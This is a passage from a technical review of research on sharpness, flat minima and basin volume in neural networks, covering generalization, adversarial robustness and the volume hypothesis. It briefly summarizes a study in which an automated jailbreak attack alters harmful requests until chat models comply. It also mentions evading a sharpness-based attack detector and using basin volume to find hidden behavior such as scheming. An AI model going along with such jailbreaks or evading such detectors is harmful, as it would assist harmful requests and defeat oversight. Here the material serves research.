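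This is weak support for the flat-minima hypothesis, because extreme flatness in a layer was associated with failure. Abdollahpoorrostam gives layer-by-layer results for only four models and reports no correlation coefficient. The sharpness measurements also used the hard photographs, and anyone with those photographs and their labels can measure accuracy on them directly.

### Fragile measures, more data and corrupted images

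Zhang and Louis tested whether measures used to predict accuracy stay constant when accuracy does. They trained standard image networks, including ResNet-50 with about 24 million weights, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. Their most extreme case was the path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along every route through the network and is not a sharpness measure. On small training sets, it fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 when they replaced ordinary gradient descent with Adam, though test error barely changed. It returned to 100,000 or more when they cut Adam's learning rate tenfold, again with little change in test error.

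PAC-Bayes measures, which are closer to sharpness, were steadier but also had problems. Under Adam, several kept growing long after the network classified every training example correctly. Raising the learning rate changed which of two variants gave the larger value. The version in the formula above was also nearly the same for MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10, so it does not reflect how hard a dataset is, which is one of the main influences on accuracy.

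Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should react to the choice of optimizer, since optimizers affect generalization, but only where that choice changes the predictions. They prove that, for networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can inflate the weights throughout training without changing the function at any step. Any measure that grows with the weights will then grow without limit while the test error stays the same.

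They prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly, but it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot help someone choose between two training runs.

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data, which affects accuracy much more than most training settings do. They trained one MNIST network on 60 examples and another on all 60,000, then compared them on the loss landscape of the 60 examples, which both networks fit. To estimate the volume of the low-loss region around each network, they moved its weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a cutoff. The network trained on 60 examples had by far the larger region, meaning it was flatter, but classified only 67.5 percent of test images correctly, against 97.7 percent for the other. On CIFAR-10,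 with networks of up to about 1.7 million weights, test accuracy was 19.7 percent for the flatter solution and 52.8 percent for the sharper one.

A plausible reason is that a network that fits 60,000 examples satisfies many more constraints than one that fits 60, so fewer changes to its weights are harmless. Fitting wrong labels adds constraints too. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labeled examples to the training set, the region also shrank, even when these made up only about 3 percent of the data, and those networks generalized badly. Most sharp solutions generalize badly, although the solutions that generalize best are also sharp.

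Sharpness can rise without any loss of accuracy on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, because the boundary between the rings had less room to move, but every network still classified all test points correctly. Training on random labels, which the networks memorized, raised sharpness far more.

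None of this contradicts Keskar's result. Fan and colleagues found that, within a single dataset, smaller batches led to larger low-loss regions and better accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relation between region size and accuracy was noisy and depended on the problem and the amount of data. Their results on grokking are harder to reconcile with earlier work. In small networks learning modular arithmetic, the low-loss region shrank steadily as the networks approached generalization, whereas Han and colleagues found that relative flatness improved sharply when generalization began. The two groups used different networks and measures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

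The most favorable recent evidence for sharpness comes from tests on corrupted images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the deepest of which was a 32-layer residual network. They computed each measure on the clean data and then tested the networks on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. They used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, looking for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the damaged images. A measure scores 0 if its pick was the best network in every group, and 1 if its pick was always the worst.

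| How the network was chosen | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input pixels | 0.135 |
| Plain sharpness | 0.144 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

Sharpness was clearly better than chance and slightly better than picking the network with the best validation accuracy. The second difference is well within the uncertainty, since the 95 percent intervals run from 0.084 to 0.188 for the best sharpness measure and from 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. The target was also the gap between results on the training data and on the damaged images, not accuracy itself, so a network that did badly on both could count as a good choice. Nakai and colleagues restricted the main comparison to networks with very low training loss, using a cutoff they had not fixed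 in advance.

Differences in learning rate were also a problem here. For one of the three architectures, Nakai and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Many measures ordered the pairs fairly reliably when that setting was weight decay, but many performed at or below chance when it was the learning rate.

### When flatness provably helps

Since rescaling can make any good network look sharp, no theorem can show that sharp networks generalize badly. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, asked whether rescaling can also make every bad network look flat. They studied networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs, and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. The hidden layer is wide enough to fit the training data exactly in many ways, only some of which generalize. They measured sharpness by the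 trace of the Hessian.

For each exact fit, they calculated the lowest trace that rescaling can reach. In one natural class of bad solutions, the hidden units point away from the directions that matter. With ReLU units and n training examples, the lowest trace in this class is larger than the minimum over all exact fits by a factor that grows at least like √n, which is about 100 for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rescaling therefore cannot make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest exact fit.

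A second theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes, and its excess test loss shrinks as the number of examples grows. In these solutions, no hidden unit has an output weight much larger than the rest. The theorem requires that a network of the same type can represent the true rule almost exactly and that the labels contain very little noise. With 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the noise must be below roughly 0.0006 when the labels vary by about 1.

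Vardhan and colleagues tested the theory at that size, in networks with about 505,000 weights. They fixed the hidden units at random and solved for the flattest output weights that fit the data. When the labels depended on five directions, the flattest solution generalized for every type of unit they tried. When the labels depended on one direction, it generalized for every type except ReLU, the most widely used.

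The theorems apply only to the flattest solutions, and they do not show that training reaches them. They also do not imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks generalizes better, though most people use the hypothesis to make that comparison. For other kinds of data, even some of the flattest solutions can generalize badly, as earlier researchers showed using inputs whose entries take only two values.

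### Why SAM can help anyway

SAM, a method designed to reduce sharpness, can improve accuracy even though sharpness is a poor predictor of it. One possible explanation is that the two findings rest on different comparisons. Tests of SAM compare networks with the same architecture, data and other settings, and among such networks the flatter ones tend to be more accurate. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SAM reached larger low-loss regions than ordinary training did and produced modestly more accurate networks. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, sharpness failed to predict accuracy mostly when the networks had been trained with different recipes.

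SAM may also help for reasons unrelated to flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformer classifiers on small images, with and without SAM, weight decay and image distortions. Each comparison used ten pairs of runs with the same starting weights and order of examples. Networks trained with these methods often did better on new images and often ended at sharper minima, even by measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Flatness was associated with a small generalization gap among networks trained without these methods, but not among those trained with both SAM and image distortions.

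Confidence may explain part of that result, since most sharpness measures fall as a classifier grows more confident. Image distortions and weight decay make networks less confident, which alone could make them look sharper.

Batch size may matter too. SAM takes its uphill step on a small batch, so it reduces the sharpness of each batch's loss landscape. Earlier work that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite found this important to SAM's success. The full dataset's landscape can have a different shape, so measuring sharpness there could miss what SAM changed.

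Experiments that push networks towards sharper solutions could help to distinguish between these explanations. Han and colleagues' penalty delayed generalization in ResNets on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and pretrained language models that classified the sentiment of sentences. But the penalty relied on the proxy that Opazo criticized, so something other than sharpness may have caused the delay.

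## Does sharpness predict resistance to adversarial inputs?

Sharpness correlated well with resistance to attack in one large set of networks trained to withstand attacks, but only when researchers measured sharpness on attacked inputs. In ordinary networks, low sharpness often reflects confidence, and a network can be as confident about a manipulated image as about a clean one. Flatter networks often handle blur and noise better, but even those that do can fail against nearly every attack.

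An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Tests on images typically limit the change in each color value to 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead of the weights. It changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

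Adversarial training runs such an attack at each training step. It searches for the allowed change to each image in the batch that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The robust loss is the loss on images attacked this way.

Resistance to adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network, differs from robustness to corruption such as blur or sensor noise. Both differ from accuracy under natural shift, such as from photographs to sketches.

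### How an input change acts like a weight change

Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, while an attacker changes the input. The first layer of a network provides a link, because it multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Adding d to the input gives W(x + d) = Wx + Wd. Adding D to the weights gives (W + D)x = Wx + Dx. The results are equal whenever Dx = Wd, and for any nonzero x this choice works:

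D = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying D by x gives Wd, because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the loss is the same.

Suppose W = (2, −1) and x = (3, 4), so Wx = 2. Adding d = (−0.5, 0.5) to the input lowers the output to 0.5. The formula gives D = (−0.18, −0.24), and applying the weights W + D = (1.82, −1.24) to the original x also gives 0.5.

The weight change D is never larger relative to W than the input change d is relative to x. So if the loss on one input stays low for every weight change up to a certain relative size, no input change up to that relative size can raise it much. This guarantee is local and weaker than it looks.

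One reason is that D depends on x. An attacker can choose a different d for every image, so the corresponding weight change also differs between images. Sharpness is usually the effect of a single weight change on the average loss. If that average rises by 0.01 over 1,000 images, the loss on one of them could still have risen by 10. A guarantee against attacks therefore requires measuring the sharpness of each image's own loss, and it covers only the images measured.

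The weight change that matches an adversarial input can also be much larger than the changes some sharpness measurements allow. Changing every value of a mid-gray image by 8/255 makes d about 6 percent as long as x, so the matching weight change can be as large as 6 percent of W. The worst-case measurements on large image models in the previous section let each weight change by only 0.2 percent.

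*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) extends the equivalence from the first layer to the whole network, using an approximation for small changes. The size of the weight change that matches a given input change depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the input compared with how strongly they respond to the weights. In this theorem, too, each image can need its own weight change.

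### Networks trained against attacks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) provide the best evidence for a link in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained 74 networks, mostly ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10 with different versions of adversarial training. They then measured how much the robust loss rose when they perturbed the weights, searching for new adversarial examples after each perturbation. For the average-case measure, they used random perturbations of up to half the size of each layer's weights. As in adaptive sharpness, scaling the perturbations to each layer's weights keeps the measure nearly unchanged when a layer is rescaled.

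Average-case sharpness of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images. The correlation was 0.54 for worst-case sharpness and 0.27 for average-case sharpness of the ordinary loss. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, which depends on the scale of the weights, did not correlate with robustness.

Much of the 0.85 may come from robust overfitting. During long adversarial training, networks keep getting better at resisting attacks on their training images but eventually get worse on test images. Stutz and colleagues found that sharpness rose as this happened. Their standard network misclassified 62.8 percent of attacked test images at the end of training, compared with 54.6 percent when they stopped training early. A method that seeks flatter solutions reduced the final error to 54.3 percent, almost the same as early stopping.

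Stutz and colleagues also measured eight public networks, all of which other researchers had stopped early. As a group, these were flatter and more robust than the 74. Among the eight, however, sharper networks tended to have lower robust loss, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 based on the published figures. The sharpest network had the lowest robust loss, and the flattest had the highest. Eight networks with different designs are too few to establish that this pattern holds generally, but they suggest that sharpness is more useful for detecting robust overfitting than for ranking networks that have avoided it.

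The measure also has limited use as a forecast, because computing it on test images requires attacking them many times, and a single round of attacks already gives the robust loss. Sharpness on training images was informative too, but less so.

### What happens along an attack

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, tracked sharpness during an attack. They trained four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ran PGD for ten steps, and computed the last-layer proxy for relative flatness on the altered image at each step. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it leveled off. The attack had crossed the boundary between two classes and ended in a flat region where the network misclassified the image.

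Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, traced this pattern to confidence. The proxy contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives to each class. The correct label doesn't appear in this sum, so a confident mistake scores the same as a confident correct answer. With two classes, the values are:

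| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Sum of p(1 − p) | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The slope is how fast the loss falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the other class's. It is steepest for the confident mistake, where the loss is close to a straight incline. The region is therefore flat only in the sense of having little curvature, and it would not count as flat under a measure based on the rise in loss, such as worst-case sharpness. The predicted label, however, is stable under small changes to either the weights or the image.

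Adversarial training moved these flat regions further from the original image but did not remove them. Walter and colleagues trained networks against changes of up to 8/255. For the most robust of these networks, a 20-step attack with a limit of 12/255 ended in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack with a limit of 24/255 reached flat ones.

Walter and colleagues also tested three chat models with seven billion weights each, using an automated attack that alters a harmful request until the model starts to comply. Averaged over 100 requests, sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna, did so less clearly for Guanaco, and stayed fairly high for Llama 2. The attack's search is harder because text changes in whole units rather than by small amounts. They suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions in all three models, but they did not test one.

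### Making a network flatter without making it safer

Multiplying a classifier's last layer by a large number can make the classifier flatter without changing the labels it assigns, so it cannot change how far an attacker has to move an image to flip its label.

Walter and colleagues scaled the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Under a standard PGD attack, the original network classified 0 percent of images correctly. Multiplying the last layer by 100 reduced the network's sharpness almost to zero and raised its accuracy under attack to 93 percent, the same as on clean images. But every adversarial example found on the original network still fooled the scaled networks. The gradients had become too small for PGD to follow, so the attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

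Adversarial training had nearly the opposite effect. The loss of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 stayed low over input distances about 20 times greater than for the ordinary network, yet the trace of its last-layer Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Ranking the two by curvature would therefore have wrongly identified the ordinary network as the more robust one. Walter and colleagues attribute the similar curvature to the robust network's lower confidence.

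Within a single network, sharpness partly predicts how well individual images resist attack. When Walter and colleagues used a much weaker attack, the loss stayed low for longer on images with low initial sharpness. This relation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100. However, the protected distances were too short to stop ordinary attacks.

A simple threshold on sharpness also distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 92 percent accuracy in one CIFAR-10 network, a result Walter and colleagues call preliminary. An attacker who knew the threshold might evade it by stopping the attack partway down from the peak in sharpness, where the network already mislabels the image but the sharpness looks normal.

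### Can flatness certify robustness?

The robustness certificate of Walter and colleagues uses both the flatness proxy and a limit on how fast the network's features can change with its input. They didn't intend the certificate to give tight guarantees in practice. The certified distance grows as sharpness falls, but it stays finite even at zero sharpness because curvature can change as the input changes.

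Opazo showed that the certificate wrongly drops the slope of each example's loss. In his two-class counterexample, the certificate limits the rise in loss to 0.0001 when the input moves by up to 0.03, but moving the input by only 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0023.

The error also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets and 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images, and moved the last layer's input features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. He used curvature alone to estimate how far the features could move without raising the loss by more than 0.10. For 24 percent of the network–image pairs, the loss could rise by more than 0.10 within that distance.

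His corrected bound keeps the slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and M is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + M²‖d‖²/8

for any change d to the features. In the counterexample, this reduces the certified distance from 0.03 to about 0.0004. For very small changes in the trained networks, the bound was typically only 4 percent above the actual rise. For changes of 1 percent of the features' length, it was typically 38 times too high.

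The corrected bound supports a narrower version of the local claim, that an example is safe within some distance if both the slope and the possible curvature are small. A guarantee about pixels also requires a limit on how fast the features change with the image. Walter and colleagues note that computing the exact limit is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

### Corrupted images

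Flatness has predicted resistance to corrupted inputs better than resistance to adversarial ones. Yoo and Yoon studied data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. They theorize that if the copies fill a small region around each image, a network that fits them all must have low loss throughout that region. Because changes to the input are equivalent to changes to the weights, the network should also have low loss for a range of nearby weights.

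The researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with five augmentation methods. The table gives each network's sharpness under random weight changes, its error on corrupted images, and its error under two kinds of PGD attack. One kind limits the overall length of the change to the image, and the other limits the change to each color value.

| Training | Sharpness | Corruption error (%) | Attack error, overall limit (%) | Attack error, per-value limit (%) |
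|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 30.5 | 77.7 | 98.5 |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 10.6 | 65.2 | 99.5 |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 19.7 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 15.2 | 70.7 | 99.6 |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 31.9 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| StyleAug | 1.14 | 30.5 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

The three flattest networks made far fewer errors on corrupted images and somewhat fewer under the first attack. All six networks failed almost completely under the second attack. A network can resist corruption but not attack because random damage moves an image mostly in harmless directions, while an attack searches for the most harmful one. Natural shift also needs its own test, because PixMix had the lowest corruption error but reduced accuracy from 68.2 to 63.7 percent on pictures of office and household objects in unfamiliar styles.

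The choice of measure matters here too. On a second sharpness measure, based on PAC-Bayes bounds, DeepAugment was by far the flattest of the six, although it had the highest corruption error. Augmentation could also reduce corruption error directly, by training the network on altered images, and make the network flatter as a side effect. Yoo and Yoon did not vary flatness while keeping the training images fixed, so their results don't show whether flatness itself helps.

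The ImageNet results also fit the theory only partly. AugMix and DeepAugment produced nearly the same share of copies close to the original image, but DeepAugment reduced corruption error from 69.4 to 56.7 percent, while AugMix reduced it only to 69.3 percent.

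## Basin volume and the kinds of solution training finds

A network with many weights can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, and many of these fail on new data. Under the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well fill far more of weight space than those that don't, so training is more likely to find them. In small networks, weights picked at random from those that fit the training data often generalize, which supports the hypothesis. But when training data are scarce, gradient-based training finds much better solutions than random picking.

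*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) proposed, under the name "volume hypothesis", that training tends to find solutions that generalize because they occupy more of weight space than solutions that don't. The usual explanation for the difference in volume is that solutions that generalize are simpler. A simple rule depends on few features of the input, so many of the weights can vary without changing it, while memorizing each example requires many weights to have specific values. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argued that random weights therefore produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Simple functions generalize well if the true pattern is also simple.

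### Two versions of the hypothesis

The strong, Bayesian form of the hypothesis treats training as drawing weights at random. The probability of ending at weights θ is proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the distribution of starting weights and L is the loss. Two solutions with the same loss and the same ρ would then be equally likely, and the training algorithm would add no further bias.

Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and the two-weight network with curvatures 100 and 1 shows one reason. Under the formula e^(−L), the final weights would spread ten times as widely along the gentle direction as along the steep one. Plain gradient descent instead shrinks the spread along the steep direction exponentially faster, so the ratio keeps growing throughout training.

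The weaker form compares whole basins. It allows training to prefer some points within a basin, but the probability of ending somewhere in the basin must be proportional to the basin's share of the starting distribution. For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two factors:

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Volume here means the share of the starting distribution that falls in the region. Density is how likely the region's points are, on average, relative to how likely they were at the start. It begins at 1 and changes during training. An even weaker version of the hypothesis requires only that volume matter more than density at the end of training.

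Basin volumes can differ enormously because differences in width multiply across dimensions. If one basin is 1 percent wider than another in every direction and the network has a million weights, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321. For training to end in both basins equally often, it would have to be more likely, by the same factor, to end at an average point in the smaller basin than at one in the larger.

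Fan and colleagues point out that many small basins whose models behave similarly can together fill more of parameter space than one large basin. The size of a single basin is therefore not enough to predict which kind of solution training will find.

### Measuring the volume around one network

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) introduced the basic method of estimating a basin's volume. The method moves the weights in a random direction and finds the distance r at which the loss crosses a chosen cutoff. For a network with two weights, the basin's area is π times the average of r² over all directions. For n weights, its volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

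This formula is correct, but a realistic number of samples gives far too low an estimate. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 along 500 axes and 0.01 along the other 500. Its true volume is 10^−1,000 times that of the unit ball. A random direction has about half its squared length along the narrow axes, so it reaches the edge at a distance of about 0.014. Raising that distance to the power 1,000 gives roughly 10^−1,850, which is too low by about 850 orders of magnitude. The result typically varies by only ten or so orders of magnitude between random directions, so taking thousands of samples barely helps. Nearly all of the true average comes from extremely rare directions that point almost entirely along the wide axes.

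Importance sampling picks those directions more often and corrects for the oversampling. In the example, we can stretch each random direction tenfold along the wide axes and shrink it tenfold along the narrow ones. The estimate then uses rⁿ/‖v‖ⁿ instead of rⁿ, where v is the rescaled vector. Every sample gives exactly 10^−1,000, because the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius 0.1 in the rescaled coordinates.

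Real basins are not perfect ellipsoids, and finding the right stretch would require the full Hessian. Scherlis and Belrose instead use the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already stores and which roughly indicates the curvature along that weight. In their smallest network, they could also compute the full Fisher information matrix. To their surprise, using it hardly improved on the plain estimate, while methods that stretched along each weight separately did much better.

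Ranking the methods did not require knowing the true volume, because the chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. The larger of two estimates is therefore almost certainly more accurate, and each estimate is best read as a lower bound.

Scherlis and Belrose made two other changes to the basic method. They set the cutoff on the KL divergence from the original network instead of on the loss, so their region contains networks that behave like the original. They also weighted each point by its probability under the distribution of starting parameters, because unweighted volumes can be infinite. For example, some pixels in their digit images were never used, so the parameters attached to those pixels could grow forever without any effect. With the weighting, the local volume is the probability that randomly chosen starting parameters would fall in the region.

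### Three models and a poisoned classifier

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that randomly drawn weights would have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a model within a KL divergence of 0.01 of Pythia 31M.

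The negative logarithm of this probability can also be read as the network's description length for someone who knows the starting distribution. For Pythia it is about 39 bits per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so either the true volume is much larger than the estimate or the starting distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute values, provided the errors are similar across networks.

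Pythia's estimated basin volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly, as expected if a network that has learned more takes longer to describe. The local learning coefficient is a related measure of complexity, based on how fast volume shrinks as the cutoff approaches zero.

The most informative comparison used a "poisoned" version of the image classifier, trained with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images, the poison set. This network still reached a low loss on its ordinary training images but generalized worse than a normally trained one. If solutions that generalize badly fill less of weight space, the poisoned network's local volume should be smaller.

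At the end of training, the network trained with poisoned data had a smaller basin volume than the other network, whether volume was measured on test images or on the ordinary training images. The result on the training images is more striking because the two networks behaved almost identically on them. The measurement revealed a difference without using any of the poisoned data. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such methods will eventually help find hidden behavior in models, such as scheming.

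For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on test images and poison images also began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first slowed all learning, which kept the volume from shrinking, and that the network overfitted only later. Comparing volumes therefore can't identify the worse network unless both have reached a similar stage of training.

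A small volume can also have more than one cause. The poisoned network had to learn an additional task, and any additional task may restrict the weights, as extra correctly labeled data did in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Local volume may therefore reflect how much a network has learned but not whether what it learned is useful.

### Do random weights generalize?

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to draw weights at random, keep only the networks that fit the training data, and measure how well they do on new data. Chiang and colleagues call this Guess & Check. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of image from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using between 2 and 32 training images.

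The same architecture can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but random draws mostly did not produce such bad solutions. The randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by gradient descent that had similar loss. Chiang and colleagues computed this loss after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without matching for loss, the networks trained by gradient descent did much better, because most random draws had a higher loss.

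In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis with far more training data. They trained a network up to a million times to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and recorded how it labeled 100 test images, which can be labeled in about 10³⁰ ways. They compared how often training produced each labeling with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. They could not feasibly draw such weights directly, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

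The same few tens of labelings made up 90 percent of the probability under both gradient training and random sampling. For each of these labelings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for gradient training and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

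The evidence against the hypothesis comes from Peleg and Hein's (2024) re-examination of Guess & Check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient training reached 83.6 percent test accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for random sampling. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, gradient training reached 96.3 percent.

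Large starting weights produce very confident outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero and its gradients are tiny, so training almost stops. Smaller starting weights let training continue, which moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images. Weight size does not affect random sampling in these networks, because rescaling a layer does not change the predicted labels. The earlier tie therefore arose because large starting weights limited gradient training.

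Peleg and Hein also started gradient training from networks that random sampling had found. These networks already fit all 16 training images, but further training improved nearly every network's performance on test data. In this setting, gradient training finds the best solutions even though they fill only a small part of the region with no training errors.

The results also depend on the network's width and depth. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the layers improved gradient training but did little for random sampling, and adding layers made random sampling worse. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simpler problem that allows proofs. They proved that random sampling generalizes worse as width grows but better as depth grows, the opposite of Peleg and Hein's finding on depth. A single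 conclusion is therefore unlikely to hold for every architecture.

### How more data changes the comparison

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images because Guess & Check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If each label were an independent random guess, fitting 32 images from two classes would take about four billion attempts on average, and fitting 600 images from ten classes would take about 10^600.

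*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by adapting a method for simulating molecules, which made it possible to use more training data. It estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance on four tasks. At low training loss, the test performance that filled the most weight space was generally as good as that of networks trained by gradient methods, or better. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

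In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict between these results and Peleg and Hein's. They tested networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), using 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Each weight could be only +1 or −1, so "volume" was the number of weight settings.

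These numbers are estimates from the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a score for each combination of training and test accuracy and raises that score each time it visits the combination. The higher a combination's score, the less likely the walk is to return to it. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the scores show how many weight settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

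For each network, Pakman and colleagues found the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images. A setting picked at random from these would almost always have a test accuracy near that value. The table shows how many percentage points higher the test accuracy was when they trained the same network by gradient descent on the full training set.

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
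|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient descent was more accurate than random sampling in every case, but its lead shrank as the amount of data increased. For the base network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 28.5 to 75.0 percent with random sampling and from 58.7 to 88.5 percent with gradient descent. The range of accuracies also narrowed with more data, so the solutions that fit were more alike.

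The trend is clear from 30 to 300 images but less clear from 300 to 600. Over that second interval, gradient descent's lead grew in one of the six cases when Pakman and colleagues trained on the full set, and in three of the six when they trained on small batches. These increases were small compared with the variation between training runs.

The trend also depends on whether one measures gradient descent's lead by the gap in accuracy or by the ratio of errors. The accuracy gap tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. But with the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so the lead grew when measured by the error ratio. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so both measures show the lead shrinking.

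Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training contributes most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this account, since random sampling did slightly better than gradient training with 10,000 images, and the two methods agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000. But the two sets of results can't be combined into a single trend, because Pakman and colleagues used two-valued weights to make the counting possible, while Mingard and colleagues used ordinary weights, only two classes and an approximation for random sampling. Pakman and colleagues also don't present their networks as models of large-scale training.

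Fan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why the amount of training data matters so much. Training on 60 MNIST images never finds the more accurate solution that training on all 60,000 finds. If the volume hypothesis is right, this is because the more accurate solution has a much smaller low-loss region. Adding data raises the loss across the larger regions, so a relatively small region becomes the largest one left. The pattern held for several image datasets, but not always for modular arithmetic or for separating points on a spiral. In those tasks, training sometimes ended in a smaller region than the one occupied by a network trained on more data.

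Data quality also matters. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels, test error was 5.8 percent with random sampling and 13.4 percent with gradient training. The labelings that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3 percent under gradient training. Wrong labels make the differences in volume between functions less extreme, so the training algorithm can affect the outcome more.

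## The local learning coefficient and the formation of abilities

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of good solutions around a trained network shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. In small transformers, changes in its estimated value coincide with new abilities appearing. In a language model with a billion weights, the link is weaker, and most of it comes from a trend across the whole model. In that model, close to the trained weights, the LLC estimate also captured almost nothing beyond ordinary curvature. Researchers have made more practical use of a related measurement, susceptibilities, to choose training data that change which rule a model learns.

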